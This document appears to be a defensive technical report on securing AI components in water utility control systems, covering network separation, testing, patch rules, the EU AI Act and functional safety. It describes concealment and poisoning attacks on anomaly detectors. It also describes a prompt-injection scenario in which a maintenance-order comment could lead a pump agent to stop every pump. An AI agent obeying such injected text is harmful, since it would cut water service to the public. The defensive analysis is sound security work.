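| No older counterpart | Protecting training data | A PLC doesn't learn from old readings, so tampering with them can't change its program |
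| | Filtering model inputs | A PLC doesn't take a sentence in a maintenance note for an instruction |
| | Limiting what an agent may do | A PLC follows a fixed program, while an agent chooses among all the actions open to it |

Conventional controls and controls for AI agents overlap somewhat. For example, PLCs have long rejected settings outside a permitted range, which is a simpler form of the limits an agent needs.

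### Controls that carry over unchanged

CISA and its co-authors prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and no outside system has standing access. They advise against letting cloud services log in to the plant's network to fetch data, as many such services do with their customers. For the pressure model, the historian would send a copy of its readings to a server outside the control zone. An attacker who took over that server would get the readings but no route back to the pumps. Where data has to go on to the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that the operator audits.

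The same idea appears in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), a guide for federal agencies and other plant owners. It describes plant networks as primarily one-way and suggests data diodes, hardware that physically allows traffic in only one direction. Diodes suit a model that only reads data, but they can't fully work for the pump agent, which has to send commands to the pump controllers and so needs at least one conduit leading in.

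Zero trust means that no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. Defenders assume an intruder has got in and check each request. CISA and its partners, including the Departments of War and Energy, consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office security methods wholesale to plants. Even a routine network scan can knock an old controller offline. Their guide covers plant equipment in general, but much of it applies directly to AI.

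Most OT networks have no authentication, so a controller may obey a command from any machine that can reach it. A vendor's promise that the pressure model is "read-only" therefore offers little protection by itself, and the network has to block commands from the model's server. On newer equipment, the operator can also set read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC, so that the pump agent could change a pump's speed but not the level at which an alarm sounds.

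Remote access by the pump agent's vendor can also be secured the same way whether the vendor is servicing a language model or a valve controller. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that all remote users must connect through. It should require a second proof of identity, such as a code or a key, and it can record the session. Operators often allow these connections only during agreed maintenance periods.

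Logging also works for AI components, provided each component has its own identity. CISA and its co-authors want logs to distinguish the AI from ordinary users and machines. Control-room staff often share an account, and if the pump agent used it too, nobody could tell afterwards whether the agent or a person had stopped a pump. The agencies also recommend keeping timestamps, inputs and outputs. For the dosing adviser, the utility should record both the recommended dose and the dose staff entered, because the difference shows whether anyone is really checking the advice.

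### Controls that need adapting

An asset inventory is a list of the equipment and software in the plant. Plant engineers usually compile it by listening to network traffic, which is safer for old devices than scanning them. That method would find the server at the works but probably not reveal that it holds two models from different vendors. An entry for an AI component should also name the model and its version, where it runs and what data it reads. CISA and its co-authors add the components that rely on the AI, which are easy to overlook. The pump agent uses demand forecasts, so a fault in the forecasting model can cause faulty pumping even when the agent itself works correctly.

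A known good state is the condition to which engineers restore a system after a fault or an attack. For a PLC, it is mostly a backup of the approved program and settings, which engineers can compare line by line with the running program. Comparing a model stored at the plant with its approved copy will also detect tampering with the file. But it won't detect drift, because the file stays the same while the plant changes. The agencies therefore tell operators to set thresholds for safe behaviour and to return to non-AI systems when performance falls below them.

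The known good state of the pressure model might consist of a digital fingerprint of its files, a set of past leaks it has to recognise, and a maximum rate of false alarms. The utility can't fingerprint the files of a hosted model, so it has to depend on test questions with known answers. These tests may also show that the vendor has changed the model without notice, but only if the change affects the answers.

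CISA's zero-trust guide describes two ways to detect intruders by their effect on the plant. One learns what is normal from past data and flags deviations, while the other defines the range of valid behaviour in advance. Learning from past data works well in a conventional plant because the traffic is repetitive. The pump agent makes traffic less repetitive because it is designed to change its behaviour with electricity prices and the weather. A detector that learned from the old schedule would either raise constant false alarms or need such wide tolerances that it missed real attacks. Fixed limits suit an agent better because a limit such as the maximum pipe pressure applies whatever the reason for the agent's actions.

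Security teams also need to look for a wider range of attacks. Many use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. CISA and its co-authors recommend adding ATLAS, MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

Testing needs the most adaptation. An engineer can test a PLC's rule for starting a pump by trying tank levels around two and four metres, but there is no equally short list for a model that reads dozens of sensors or free text. The agencies recommend testing in stages:

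1. Start with simple, quick tests on separate equipment. Simulated controllers can speed this up where physical effects don't matter.
2. Move to a realistic setup outside production, with real hardware connected to it.
3. Continue testing in the live plant, but only after the system has done well enough outside it.

The pump agent could first run against a simulated year of water demand. It could then send commands to a spare PLC connected to simulated pumps, and finally spend some months at the waterworks recommending settings that staff enter by hand. It would get permission to control the pumps directly only after these three stages.

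CISA and its co-authors also tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose the pressure model makes 200 checks a day and there is a real leak in one check out of 1,000. The model detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags only 1% of sound pipes. The share of alerts that are real is then:

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

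So about 91% of the alerts are false, even though the model is right in 99% of its checks. Two false alarms a day may be tolerable for leak detection, since a crew can check each one by listening to the pipe, but they would not be tolerable for a model that shuts down a treatment line.

### Misleading a model through data it may read

Access control determines who can write to a data source, but not whether what they write is true or whether a model will react badly to it. A sensor with valid credentials can send a wrong reading, and a contractor authorized to file a maintenance order can write anything in the comments.

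False sensor readings can also mislead conventional controllers. If a faulty gauge shows a full tank, the PLC stops the pump and the tank runs dry. But an engineer can read the program, see which false readings would be dangerous, and fit an independent float switch. With a neural network, small changes to several readings can alter the output even when each reading looks plausible on its own, and nobody can list all the dangerous combinations beforehand.

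In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested neural networks that learn how a water system normally behaves and raise an alarm when the readings don't fit. One of their two datasets came from WADI, a small water-distribution network in Singapore built for security research. On that dataset, altering 4 of the detector's 82 inputs reduced its recall, the share of attack data it flagged, from 68% to 12%.

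The starting point of 68% wasn't great, the detectors are several years old, and the test assumes an attacker who can already falsify readings inside the plant, which ordinary hardening should make difficult. Still, the drop is too large to dismiss, and it came from a handful of sensors. In the same study, cruder tampering raised more alarms unless it covered nearly all the sensors, because the false readings no longer agreed with the true ones. Having many sensors whose readings can be checked against each other is therefore real protection, as long as an attacker can't easily work out what the model has learned about them.

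False data can do more lasting damage if a model trains on it, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studied this with synthetic and real plant data, using detectors that retrained on recent readings to stay current. By falsifying some of those readings, the researchers could teach a detector to ignore a later attack. Operators can't simply turn off retraining, because it is the usual way to keep up with changes in the plant.

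Poisoning can happen without an attacker. If a pressure gauge reads low for a month and the pressure model retrains on those readings, the model may learn that low pressure is normal at that spot and stop reporting leaks there.

Neither experiment involved a language model. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they receive the vendor's instructions, the plant's data and other people's notes all as text and have no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. The dosing adviser reads shift notes and manuals, and the pump agent reads maintenance orders, so anyone who can add to these documents may be able to influence the model, even if every permission is set correctly.

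A misled pump agent is more dangerous than a misled dosing adviser, because nobody reviews the agent's decisions before they reach the pumps. For similar reasons, NIST (2026) focuses on agents in its draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST released the draft on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. It intends the catalogue as a common vocabulary for future standards, so the document doesn't yet give operators rules to follow.

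### Controls with no older counterpart

To protect training data, an operator first has to know where the data is and who can change it. CISA and its co-authors recommend keeping it under the organisation's control and working with the model developer on a programme to preserve the data's integrity. The water utility could keep dated copies of the historian's records, restrict who can correct old readings, and compare each new batch with lab results and repair logs before the pressure model learns from it. The month with the faulty gauge should stand out, because the low readings would suggest a leak that the repair crews never found. The utility can't do the same for the language models it rents, because another company chose their training data.

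Numeric model inputs are fairly easy to filter. Software can reject a tank level that rises by two metres in a minute, or a flow reading that disagrees with the meter downstream. These checks won't catch every careful falsification, but they limit what an attacker can falsify undetected. The agencies also want plant staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage, or what they can see and hear at the machine.

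Text is harder to filter. A program that searches for suspicious phrases will miss many, because an instruction can be worded in so many ways. It is safer to keep free text away from the model where possible. The pump agent only needs to know which pump is out of service and for how long, so the utility can pass it those fields from the maintenance order and drop the comments. Removing free text would make the dosing adviser much less useful, because reading notes is a large part of its job. For that kind of tool, CISA and its co-authors suggest inspecting outputs and screening prompts for sensitive data, which reduces the risk but leaves a good part of it.

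The last control is to limit what an agent may do, for example by setting a range of pump speeds, a maximum rate of change and a maximum number of starts per hour. The PLC or another device outside the model should enforce these limits. Writing them into the agent's instructions is the weakest option, because a successful prompt injection may override them.

Limits on single actions aren't enough. Stopping any one of the utility's pumps may be harmless, but stopping all of them at breakfast time would leave the town without water pressure. Someone also has to work out which combinations are dangerous and block them. For complex processes, this may require a guard, which is a simple, separately built controller that overrides the AI near an unsafe state.

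### General standards for AI security

Two documents written for AI in general cover some of these newer controls, though neither is specific to plants.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes that many organisations already use. The profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, goes through these outcomes one by one under three headings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first matters most for AI components in a plant. The draft of SP 800-82 follows the same framework, which should make it easier for an operator to combine the two documents.

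A year later, the profile is still unfinished. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The name changed because a September executive order required agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Megas and colleagues also mention a series of control overlays for AI systems that NIST is developing. These would help operators choose and prioritise specific controls, so they may be more useful in practice than the profile.

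The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has already published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, TS 104 223. CISA and its co-authors recommend that operators look at it, along with other AI standards. The document builds on a British government code of practice and sets out thirteen principles covering design through disposal. ETSI has since issued a full European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223.

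The ETSI principles include tracking and protecting data and models, documenting them along with the prompts, testing, and monitoring the system's behavior. They also cover disposing of models safely, which operators could easily forget. Models can retain patterns from their training data, so the files of a retired pressure model need the same care as old network diagrams. But the requirements don't address tank levels, pressure surges or any other physical process, so operators have to work out for themselves what "secure" means for a model that runs pumps.

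### Applying the controls to the pump agent

The pump agent needs every control in the table, because it both reads text and changes settings.

| Control | At the pump agent | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | Its own zone, with one conduit to the pump controllers and none to the chlorine equipment or safety system | The conduit has to let commands in |
| Access control | Its own account, which can change pump speeds and start times only; vendor access through a jump host at agreed times | Someone who misleads the agent can use everything the account allows |
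| Logging | A separate identity, with the data it read and the commands it sent | The log may not explain why it acted |
| Asset inventory | The model, its version, its data sources, and its reliance on the demand forecast | The vendor may not know all the details of the model |
| Known good state | Fingerprints of its files and a set of past days that it has to handle well | Next summer may be unlike any of those days |
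| Intrusion detection | Alarms on pressure, tank levels and the number of pump starts | Slow or minor harm within the limits |
| Testing | Simulation, then a spare controller, then recommendations only | Inputs that nobody thought to try |
| Protecting training data | Checks on the demand records behind the forecasts | The utility has no control over how the developer trained the model |
| Filtering inputs | Fixed fields from maintenance orders, and checks on implausible levels | A false entry in a permitted field |
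| Limiting actions | Speed range, rate of change and minimum number of running pumps, all enforced by the PLC | Wasteful but permitted choices |

Suppose a contractor's maintenance order includes a comment that all pumps at the largest station must stop at seven in the morning for a test. The comment might be an attack, or the contractor might have copied it from another job. The contractor is authorised to file orders, and the agent is authorised to read them and to stop pumps. The firewall would let the order through because the traffic is normal. If the utility relied only on the three controls that carry over unchanged, the agent could stop the pumps, and the log would record the shutdown.

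The input filter keeps the comment from reaching the agent. If the utility decides to let comments through because contractors put useful details in them, the PLC still blocks any command to stop the last pump. Pressure drops but doesn't disappear, an alarm sounds, and plant staff take over. The log identifies the agent separately and includes the text it read, so staff can find the order within minutes instead of suspecting a colleague or a broken valve.

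A small utility probably can't do all of this at once. The separate account and the PLC limits are the best place to start, because they are cheap and the people who already maintain the controllers can set them up without knowing about AI. Restricting maintenance orders to fixed fields is nearly as simple. Realistic testing costs much more because it requires a model of the pipe network and spare hardware.

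The cheapest option is to leave the agent in the last stage of testing, where it recommends settings and staff enter them. The utility would lose some of the savings, because staff won't get up at night to change settings when the electricity price is low. But staff could reject a bad setting that the agent recommended because of a misleading comment, and the pump controllers would no longer need a conduit for the agent's commands.

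## Updating AI components in plants that rarely change

The utility's staged tests validate only one version of the pump agent, and the vendor may release several more before the tests finish. The rules for updating control equipment are designed for vendors that issue only occasional patches and plants that take months to install them.

### Why plants change slowly

Installing an update often requires a restart, so utilities wait for an outage window, a planned period when part of the plant is shut down or staff run it by hand. Some plants have only one or two a year. In *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, Parsons calls planned maintenance windows the safest time for updates and cites a SANS survey in which 34% of teams apply vendor-validated patches on a schedule that engineers have set and tested beforehand.

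Operating system patches can break control software, so the vendor tests the two together before approving a patch. An operator that installs a patch before approval may lose its support contract.

A change can also invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Many plants have a procedure called management of change, in which engineers work out how a new valve, alarm limit or program might affect known hazards before anyone installs it. NIST advises plants to align changes in computer configuration with that procedure, in guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*.

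According to NIST, an OT system can last more than 20 years, and the vendor may stop supporting its software before then. Once support ends, operators rely on compensating controls, such as a firewall that inspects all traffic to a controller too old to run anti-malware software.

This caution is reasonable because equipment that has run safely for ten years has passed a long test, and any change means repeating part of it.

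### What the patch and baseline rules require

The North American grid standards set fixed intervals for security patches. Under NERC's *CIP-007-7*, an operator of a medium- or high-impact system has to:

1. Identify the sources that release security patches for its systems.
2. Check those sources at least every 35 days and decide which new patches apply.
3. Within 35 days of finishing that check, install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk in another way.

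A patch released just after a check may therefore wait about ten weeks for a decision. Installation can take longer because the operator sets the timetable in its plan and a senior manager can extend it. This flexibility lets plants with rare outage windows follow the rule. The version now in force, CIP-007-6, has the same intervals.

The rule applies only to systems that can be updated and have a source of patches. A commentary on Energy Central also criticises the rule for not accounting for how much risk each patch removes. Operators must deal with every applicable security patch, even when their time would be better spent on updates that the rule doesn't require.

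A companion standard, CIP-010, deals with changes to a system's configuration. In the current version, CIP-010-4, the operator keeps a baseline, which is a record of five things:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial and open-source applications, with their versions
- custom software
- open network ports
- installed security patches

The operator must authorise any change from this baseline, check that the change hasn't weakened security, and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the operator must also test changes beforehand and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

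NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), which replaces this version in July 2028, no longer requires a baseline. It instead requires operators to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of technical security controls such as firewalls, login systems and malware protection. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that updating a record within 30 days is not a security objective in itself, and that such records become less useful when software moves between machines automatically. Operators may still keep baselines, and NERC expects many to do so. The new rule sets no deadline for authorisation, so staff can make an emergency change and get approval afterwards.

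Outside the grid, operators can use the patch guidance in the IEC 62443 series. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015) has separate recommendations for operators and product suppliers. It covers testing, outage scheduling, phased installation and rollback, and its sample deadlines depend on a patch's severity. IEC defined the procedures for security patches but says they may also suit other updates. The American edition, ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), gives no guidance on reducing risk between discovering a flaw and creating a patch. For AI, that period may never end because prompt injection has no complete fix.

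### Which AI changes the rules would catch

An AI component can change in at least four ways. The table again treats the components as if they were in a medium- or high-impact grid control centre, where CIP applies.

| Change | Example | Patch rule (CIP-007) | Baseline (CIP-010-4) | Revised rule (CIP-010-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to correct drift | The pressure model learns from last year's readings | No | Only if the operator records the model as software | Usually no |
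| New model version | The pump agent's vendor ships a newer model | Only if it fixes a security flaw | Yes, if it arrives as a new software version | Only if it alters a security control, though the operator must check the source and integrity of new software |
| Hosted model altered or withdrawn | The dosing adviser's supplier replaces the model | No | No | No |
| Changed prompts or tools | The vendor rewrites the pump agent's instructions or connects it to a weather service | No | Only if it adds software or opens a port | Only if it alters a security control, such as network access |

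Retraining is the usual remedy for drift. The pressure model drifts if its inputs change, such as when the utility replaces its gauges, or if the same inputs come to mean something different. After a new housing estate opens, a pressure drop at seven in the morning may be caused by showers rather than a leak. CISA and its co-authors recommend tracking performance indicators, reviewing them regularly with vendors, and using statistical checks to detect unusual outputs. The statistical checks may miss slow drift because the outputs change little from week to week, so the utility also has to compare the model's alerts with what repair crews find.

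Retraining can change every parameter in a model while the program around it stays the same. Texas RE, which oversees the standards in Texas, states in its *CIP 201* training material that changes to functionality without a cybersecurity impact aren't security patches. The patch rule therefore doesn't apply to retraining, even if the retrained model misses half the leaks.

According to NERC, the revised CIP-010 requires an operator to authorise a change to how antivirus software updates itself, but not the regular updates to its list of known malware. By that reasoning, retraining a model that detects intruders would probably not need authorisation either. But retraining can change how the model classifies all its inputs, whereas a new malware signature typically adds one item to a list.

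A new model version is easier to notice because the vendor announces it and someone has to install it. The required checks cover where the software came from and whether it weakens security, but not whether the pump agent still runs the pumps well.

When the supplier of a hosted model changes it, nothing changes on the plant's own computers, so the operator has no patch to assess or baseline to update. The operator's legal position stays the same, however. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that grid operators remain responsible for demonstrating compliance when other companies perform functions for them. If the supplier withdraws the model, the component stops working altogether, which is even further from what a patch rule covers.

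Prompt changes are the easiest to overlook. Adding one line, "prefer the cheapest schedule", to the pump agent's instructions could affect the pumps more than a new model version would. A new tool, meaning a program or data source the agent can call, is more likely to come under the rules because it often needs a new connection.

The revised CIP-010 could be weaker for AI than the old version. The old baseline includes all custom software, while the new rule depends on whether security controls are affected. Both versions are meant to stop unauthorised changes and compromise, not to judge forecast quality. Operators can fill the gap by recording the model version, the date of the training data, the prompt and the permitted tools, and sending changes to any of them through their usual approval process.

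### What happens when the schedules don't match

Suppose the pump agent's vendor releases a version every 6 weeks, while the utility accepts changes every 26 weeks. If the utility installs a version on its release day, the vendor will release four more before the next window, in weeks 6, 12, 18 and 24. With different timing, there could be five. The utility then has to test several updates together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem.

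Security fixes also have to wait for the next window. A fix is equally likely to come out at any point between two windows, so the average wait is 26 ÷ 2 = 13 weeks, and the longest is almost 26. If the utility needs four weeks for testing before each window, the average rises to 17. These waits become riskier if AI helps attackers find flaws sooner.

With the dosing adviser, the utility may have too little time rather than too long a wait. Suppose the supplier withdraws the hosted model at 8 weeks' notice. The notice can arrive at any point in the 26-week cycle, so the chance that no change window falls within it is:

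(26 − 8) ÷ 26 = 18 ÷ 26 ≈ 69%

If the utility needs the first four weeks to test a replacement, it can use only a window that falls in the last four, and the chance of not getting one rises to 22 ÷ 26, or about 85%. It would need 30 weeks' notice to be sure of a window.

These figures depend on treating the adviser like a PLC, which isn't really necessary. Staff can read the manual while the adviser is offline, and replacing the adviser doesn't stop a pump. Parsons makes a similar point about conventional systems, where updates to site-wide servers may disrupt less if staff can keep using the screens built into lower-level equipment. The utility could therefore allow changes to the adviser every month. Testing speed would then be the limit, and a small utility may struggle to test a replacement in eight weeks.

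### Whether the AI Act rewards leaving models alone

The AI Act gives vendors a legal reason to avoid improvements. High-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from its duties unless they undergo "significant changes in their design", as McCann FitzGerald quotes the wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) instead says the duties apply to systems "substantially modified" after that date. The difference probably matters little, because a recital in the original Act treats the two phrases as equivalent in substance.

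The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had such an assessment. Retraining the pressure model on newer readings from the same sensors, for the same purpose, seems unlikely to count as substantial, but replacing the language model inside the pump agent might well count, even if the new model is safer.

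The exemption therefore discourages vendors from improving their models, and it discourages large improvements most. A vendor that keeps selling small fixes can avoid the paperwork, but one that redesigns a weak product has to do all of it. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal strengthened this incentive by letting a vendor that had put one unit on the market before the deadline keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stayed the same. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) calls the treatment of existing systems a significant divergence from the approach for hardware products. If courts read the final law as allowing such continued sales, a vendor could still be selling its 2027 design in 2032.

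Several things weaken the incentive to avoid improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those at many municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Customers can demand compliance in their contracts, and a vendor with an outdated product may lose sales to competitors. There is also a reasonable argument for some exemption, because without one an operator might have to switch off a leak detector that works well when its vendor can't document ten-year-old training data. An end date for every exempt system, like the one for public authorities, would keep this protection and remove much of the reason to avoid improvements.

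### Fixed versions, parallel running and rollback

The simplest way to prevent unexpected model changes is to fix the version. A model on the utility's own server stays the same until somebody replaces its files. For a hosted model, the utility must request a named version rather than the newest one, and the supplier still decides how long to keep that version available. A contract may secure longer notice before the supplier withdraws it. Fixing the version does not address drift, and it leaves known flaws in place.

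Before switching to a new version, the utility can run it alongside the old one. Both receive the same data, but only the old version's output reaches the staff or the equipment. This works well for the pressure model because its alerts don't affect the pipes, and crews can check any place where the two versions' results differ.

However, parallel running takes a long time to test a model on rare events. With the figures used earlier (200 checks a day and a real leak in one check out of 1,000), an eight-week trial would include only about 11 real leaks. A new model that detects 85% of leaks, compared with 95% for the old one, would have a 0.85¹¹ ≈ 17% chance of catching all 11. The utility should therefore also test the new model on past leaks from the utility's records.

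Parallel running has another weakness for the pump agent because the new version doesn't control the pumps. If the new version would have started a pump at 3 a.m. but the old version left it off, the tank level at 4 a.m. reflects the old version's decision, and the new version makes its later choices in a situation it wouldn't have created. A parallel run can reveal individual commands that look dangerous, but the utility needs a simulation to see the combined effect of a whole night of the new version's decisions.

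Rollback means restoring the previous version after an update goes wrong. For AI, the utility has to keep the old model files together with the matching prompts, settings and tool permissions, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. Rollback is a poor choice if the old version has a serious security flaw, and it is impossible once the supplier has withdrawn a hosted model. In both cases the utility needs a tested fallback for running the process without the AI component. CISA and its co-authors want operators to include steps for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their existing safety and incident procedures.

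### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. An AI model that reads scans may improve with new data, but a full review of every retrained version would take too long. A change in the law in December 2022 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

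A plan for the pressure model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on the latest two years of readings, with the same sensors and the same purpose |
| Tests | Finds at least 47 of 50 known leaks kept out of the training data, including recent ones, and averages no more than two false alarms a day over four weeks in parallel |
| If it fails | Staff keep or restore the old version and rely on the ordinary alarms |
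| Needs a full review | New types of sensor, a different kind of model, or permission to close valves |

The recent leaks matter because a test set that never changes would reward a model for understanding the network as it used to be.

Existing rules leave room for such plans. As evidence of authorisation, NERC accepts records that approve a system for making changes automatically, so an operator may not need to approve each change separately. Similarly, when a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, the AI Act doesn't count changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in its initial assessment. This partly offsets the incentive to freeze old products, because a vendor relying on the exemption has no assessment in which to plan later updates.

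The FDA's approach to medical devices only partly transfers to industrial plants. The agency reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, but no regulator routinely does this for AI in a waterworks. Approval would fall to the vendor, which wants to ship the update, or to an operator that may lack the expertise to judge it. Plants also differ, so retraining on local data produces a slightly different model at each site, and a vendor can learn little about one utility's model by testing another's. The approach also suits retraining much better than switching to a new language model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the new model will behave differently.

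### Drift against review

One objection to any update policy is that frozen models drift, while frequently updated ones go unreviewed. CISA's joint guidance doesn't resolve this, because it recommends continuously refining models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment, but doesn't specify how often.

A plant that updates everything on one schedule must either let its models degrade or review them constantly. Suppose the pressure model's detection rate drops by one percentage point each month. It would fall from 95% to 89% between two maintenance windows 26 weeks apart. Monthly retraining would prevent most of that loss, but if each full review took four weeks, the staff would never finish reviewing. With an update plan approved in advance, they review the retraining method once and then check only the test results for each update. A mistake would do fairly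 little harm, since the model has no write access.

Freezing the pump agent has fewer drawbacks. Its language model receives current tank levels and electricity prices each time it makes a decision, so even a year-old version uses current data. The demand forecast it relies on is the part most likely to drift. The utility can retrain the forecast separately, though a bad forecast can still lead to bad pumping. Updates to the agent itself can wait for a full review unless a serious security flaw justifies an emergency change. The PLC's limits on pump speed and starts per hour apply to every version.

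The dosing adviser is the most difficult of the three because the utility can't freeze it permanently or be sure of hearing about every change. Repeating the utility's test questions every week would catch large changes, but not a small shift in advice about an unusual combination of water quality and temperature that the questions don't cover. An on-site model would give the utility control over updates, but the utility would have to run and secure the model itself.

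## Relying on models that cannot be fully explained

Weekly test questions can show the utility that the dosing adviser still answers those questions correctly, but not how it arrives at its answers. The pressure model and the pump agent have the same problem. One argument for keeping such components out of plants altogether goes like this:

1. Safety certification and incident investigation both compare what a system did with a specification of what it should have done.
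2. A learned model has no complete specification.
3. Nobody can reliably trace the model's decisions to their causes.
4. Therefore, nobody can certify a learned model or investigate its failures.

The argument against relying on models that cannot be fully explained is strong when a model performs a safety function by itself, but much weaker when a simpler device can stop the model's mistakes.

### What certification and investigation require

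Safety engineers certify individual functions. At the waterworks, one function closes the chlorine cylinder valve within five seconds when the gas in the store room exceeds a set concentration. In the ISA (2024) scheme, a hazard analysis sets the safety integrity level (SIL) each function must meet. For functions that a plant rarely needs, SIL 1 means fewer than one failure in 10 demands, SIL 2 fewer than one in 100, SIL 3 fewer than one in 1,000 and SIL 4 fewer than one in 10,000.

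IEC 61508 is the general standard for such functions and mainly concerns companies that develop safety equipment. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The complete set, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), fills 1,411 pages in English and French. Both standards depend on a written specification, because an assessor cannot check the valve without a stated gas limit and closing time.

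The claim about specifications is therefore right for safety functions, but most plant software doesn't perform one. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity doesn't need a SIL if something else reliably prevents the tank from overflowing.

Investigators do not need a full description of what the pump agent should do in every situation. An overflowing tank is a failure under any specification, and they can establish that the agent left the pump running.

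### Why learned models lack a specification

The pressure model is meant to flag leaks and nothing else. A safety assessor needs a more detailed description of which readings should count as a leak, but nobody can write one. If someone could, the utility would program it into a PLC and wouldn't need the model.

The standards bodies accept this point. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report on using AI in or around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), includes the heading "Non-existence of an a priori specification", with neighbouring headings on limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour.

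The report's introduction also describes an exception for models whose inputs and output are linked by a known scientific relationship. Such a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets safety requirements. For example, a model of tank level can use the known relationship between the level, inflow, outflow and the area of the tank. No comparable equation covers every pattern of pressure readings that a leaking pipe can produce. The report also warns that a model which keeps learning from common cases may move away from rare but real ones, and that each update takes it further from the behaviour engineers tested.

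According to Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Strictly speaking, the entry covers only AI used to correct faults, and "not recommended" is not a ban, because a developer can justify the choice to the assessor. Some people have still read it as a ban. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), for example, describes AI as previously "forbidden" in the industry.

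A third edition is nearly ready. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sorts AI into three technology classes taken from TR 5469. The draft scope, published for comment in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, treats them differently:

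| Class | Meaning | Software in the draft scope | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and check it under existing safety standards | Covered | A one-line demand formula |
| II | Existing standards aren't enough, but known extra methods can make up the difference | Covered, with the added requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | A small leak detector with a narrow task |
| III | Nobody has identified methods that would make up the difference | Not covered | The language models behind the dosing adviser and the pump agent |

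The examples in the last column are a judgement, since the draft doesn't classify particular products. If they are right, the claim that nobody can certify a learned model is too broad. A developer could probably certify a narrow one, though it would take more work than certifying a PLC program.

The extra requirements for class II may arrive late. The third part of TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It is still listed as a committee draft, and comments on it closed in April 2026. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a safety engineer's comment on TR 5469, treats how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question, and for language models it remains open.

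### How often explanations find the true cause

Most methods for explaining an alarm use attribution, which scores how much each sensor contributed to it. A typical method replaces one sensor's readings with normal ones and measures how far the alarm score falls. If normal flow readings make the alarm disappear, the flow meter ranks first.

Explaining an alarm by replacing sensor readings is difficult because plant sensors depend on each other. If a method replaces the flow reading but keeps the tank level, it can create a state that never occurs, such as a tank that fills without any inflow. The detector's response to an impossible state is poor evidence about the real alarm. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. It searches the plant's normal records for three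 periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly, and takes the replacement readings from those periods.

They tested it on SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant built for security research. Its records cover 41 attacks and 51 sensors and actuators. The table gives the average share of true causes that appeared among each method's top candidates. The first row gives the share expected from random guessing.

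| Method | True causes in the top 3 | True causes in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP, a widely used general method | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS, the best earlier method tested | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| The new method, in its better version | 53.7% | 69.4% |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance, yet it is the kind of general-purpose tool a vendor might add to a product and advertise as "explainable AI". The new method is a large improvement, but plant staff who inspected its top three candidates would still miss nearly half of the true causes. The detector was much better than any of the explanations: it caught 90% of the attack data, and 95% of the data it flagged came from real attacks.

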